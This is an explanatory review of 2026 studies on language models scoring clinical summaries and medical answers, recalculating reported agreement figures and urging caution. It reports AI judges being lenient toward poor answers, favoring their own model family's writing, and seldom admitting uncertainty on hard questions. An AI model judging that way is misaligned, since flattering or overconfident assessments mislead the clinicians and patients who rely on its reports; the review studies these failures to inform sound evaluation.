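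The best model was OpenAI's o3-mini, with five scored examples in its prompt. Its ICC with the physicians was 0.818 (interval 0.772 to 0.854). Each evaluation took the model 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes.

The published figure is an ICC(3,k), which measures the consistency of an average. Here there are apparently two scores to average, the physicians' median and the model's. The inverse Spearman-Brown formula gives the agreement between those two medians without the extra averaging:

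| Model used as judge | Published ICC | ICC without averaging (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini with five examples | 0.818 | 0.69 |
| Several copies of o3-mini in discussion | 0.768 | 0.62 |
| o3-mini on problem lists from another hospital | 0.710 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 0.560 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.332 | 0.20 |

The lower figure for o3-mini is close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 that Croxford and colleagues also report. It is still a good result, but it is less impressive partly because half of the original summaries were deliberately bad, which makes agreement easier.

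The interval is also too narrow for 40 summaries, which would give about 0.66 to 0.90. Its width fits roughly 300 scores, so the researchers apparently calculated one ICC from the scores for all the attributes. Some of the agreement may then come from the model and the physicians both scoring "comprehensible" higher than "cited", for example, even if they disagreed about which summaries were more comprehensible. Separate ICCs for correctness and completeness would be more useful to a hospital.

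The model was also lenient, usually giving the same score as the physicians or one point higher. That doesn't lower a consistency ICC, but it could let a poor summary pass a fixed standard. The group of o3-mini copies had a lower ICC but erred about equally in both directions. Their discussions could still miss errors, though. In one example, the copies assigned to be harsh and generous both gave a 5 for organization, and the copy in charge accepted it. The physicians' median was 3, and o3-mini working alone also gave a 3 because it had identified an event out of order.

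Croxford and colleagues also found no significant change in the physicians' ICC when they added the best model to the panel or substituted it for one of the seven. This is a weak test because one useless reader does not lower the ICC of a large panel much. If seven readers have a single-reader ICC of 0.57, the ICC for their average is 0.90. Adding an eighth reader who scores at random would lower it only to about 0.86, and replacing one of the seven with a random scorer would lower it to about 0.83.

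*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* also concerns clinical summaries and gives models the narrower task of checking facts. It concludes that a "jury" of several models can reliably replicate physicians' judgments on this task. This is encouraging because readers can settle a question of fact by checking the source notes, which they can't do for a question about conciseness.

### Weaker results outside summarization

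Most of the 2026 studies of models as judges concern diagnosis, treatment or answers to questions, so they are indirect evidence about summaries. But they show how much a model's performance as a judge can vary between tasks.

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physician scores of answers about diagnosis and patient management in a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. They asked eight models to score the answers using the published scoring rules. No base model, meaning one without extra training for the job, matched the agreement between physicians on all five tasks. Even choosing the best model separately for each task wasn't enough:

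| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best base model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Boston emergency cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| *NEJM* case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

On the landmark cases, Claude agreed with the physicians only 28 percent of the time and GPT-5 only 30 percent. Of the three models, Claude gave the lowest scores on the case conferences and the highest on the emergency cases, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct its scores.

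Training helped more than longer prompts did. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. The trained model, PrecepTron, matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement on three of the five tasks. When the researchers did not balance high and low scores in the training data, accuracy on one task hardly changed, but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the model had drifted toward the most common scores. This is a danger with clinical summaries, where a judge that nearly always gives a 5 can look accurate.

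*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of second opinions written by models, cites two other studies as reasons for caution. In one, by Shi and colleagues, more than 400 physicians rated models' work on real clinical cases, and their ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. That study was not specifically about summaries.

The other is Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. Six clinicians and five models scored answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Scores from the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, were equivalent to the clinicians' on 4 of 11 criteria, and those from the best weighted jury of models were equivalent on 5. Every model except GPT-5 was too lenient about irrelevant content, but the models did not show the same pattern with missing information. If models are also too lenient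 about irrelevant content in summaries, a model would be a poor third reader for conciseness, the quality on which readers most need help.

Bokov and colleagues used physicians' ratings to tune their benchmark's judge separately for each criterion. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average error fell to 0.50 points for management but stayed at 1.67 for the quality of the clinical conclusion. Scoring every report 1.5 would produce an error of at most 1.5 points, though this comparison is approximate because the published errors include penalties. A judge's good result on one criterion is therefore no reason to trust it on another.

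### Why matching physicians can be easy

Researchers often conclude that a model is good enough because it agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other. This standard is easy to meet when physicians hardly agree. Gemini met it on the landmark cases while disagreeing with the physicians on about a third of the answers.

The Stanford study's single-reader ICC for completeness was about 0.25. If readers' errors are independent, two readers' scores will have a correlation of 0.25, and each reader's scores will have a correlation of 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with the true differences between summaries. These are the correlations we would then expect for two different judges:

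| Judge | With true quality | With one physician | With the average of nine physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as one physician | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

A model that matches physicians here would have a correlation of 0.25 with a single physician. Even a perfect judge would reach only 0.50, because the physician's own errors lower the correlation. Comparing the model with many physicians' average score makes it much easier to tell a mediocre judge from an excellent one.

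Averaging can also make a model appear to beat physicians. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites work by Bedi and colleagues in which a jury of three models agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other. In the example above, if three models were each only as good as one physician and made independent errors, their average score would correlate at 0.35 with a physician's, compared with 0.25 between two physicians. Averaging the scores of three physicians would give the same benefit, so a fair test compares a jury of three models with a panel of three physicians.

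How well a model agrees with human readers also depends on which readers are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 nonclinical summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had scored. One model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Both panels' average scores were reliable, so checking reliability alone would not have revealed that the panels valued different things. A model that agrees with radiologists about a summary may likewise be a poor substitute for oncologists.

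### Errors that models share

Adding a reader helps most when the new reader makes different mistakes. A language model used as a reader may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary, because both learned from similar text. For example, if one model expands an abbreviation wrongly, another may accept the same expansion as correct.

If ten summaries contain serious errors and a judge normally misses 30 percent of errors, it will miss three of the ten on average. If the judge makes the same mistake as the writer in five of the ten, it will miss those five and 30 percent of the rest, or 6.5 on average. Running the same judge seven times and taking the median would make its scores steadier but would not remove the shared mistakes.

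Williams and colleagues found signs of such shared blind spots. Average kappa was 0.53 between pairs of models, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians, and only 0.22 between a model and a clinician. None of the models flagged any demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although local clinicians saw some, so agreement among a jury of these models would have been very weak evidence that there was no bias. Several models also gave much higher scores to longer answers.

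The four models that Afrasyab tested as judges also erred mostly on the lenient side, so averaging their scores would still produce a lenient score. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 answers that the clinicians had rejected, and rejected only one that they had accepted. Even Grok, the most balanced of the four, made ten lenient errors and four strict ones.

Models may also favor their own writing, but the evidence is mixed. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), four of five models rated their own answers more favorably than models from other families did. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, whose rankings of the tools correlated slightly negatively with specialists' rankings. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in the three leading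 models they tested.

Croxford and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-4o either, and it often scored its own summaries lower than another model did. They don't report the same check for o3-mini, their best judge, which comes from the same company as GPT-4o. People have a similar bias. The Rwandan clinicians preferred answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any model preferred answers from its own family.

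A hospital that wants to use a model as a judge should choose one from a different family than the model that writes its summaries, and test it on errors that physicians have already found in those summaries. The hospital should measure the judge's detection rate separately for each kind of error, as with human readers, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

When readers disagree, a language model is more useful for pointing out possible errors than as an extra vote. It can list the statements in a summary that it can't find in the source notes, and a clinician can check each one. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which covers answers to surgical patients' questions, similarly recommends having the model screen large numbers of answers and pass uncertain or risky ones to a person.

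That arrangement depends on the model flagging its own uncertainty. In the German study, physicians declined to judge more often as the questions became harder, but seven of the nine models declined in at most about 0.5 percent of cases. Clinicians should therefore also check a random sample of the summaries the model passed.
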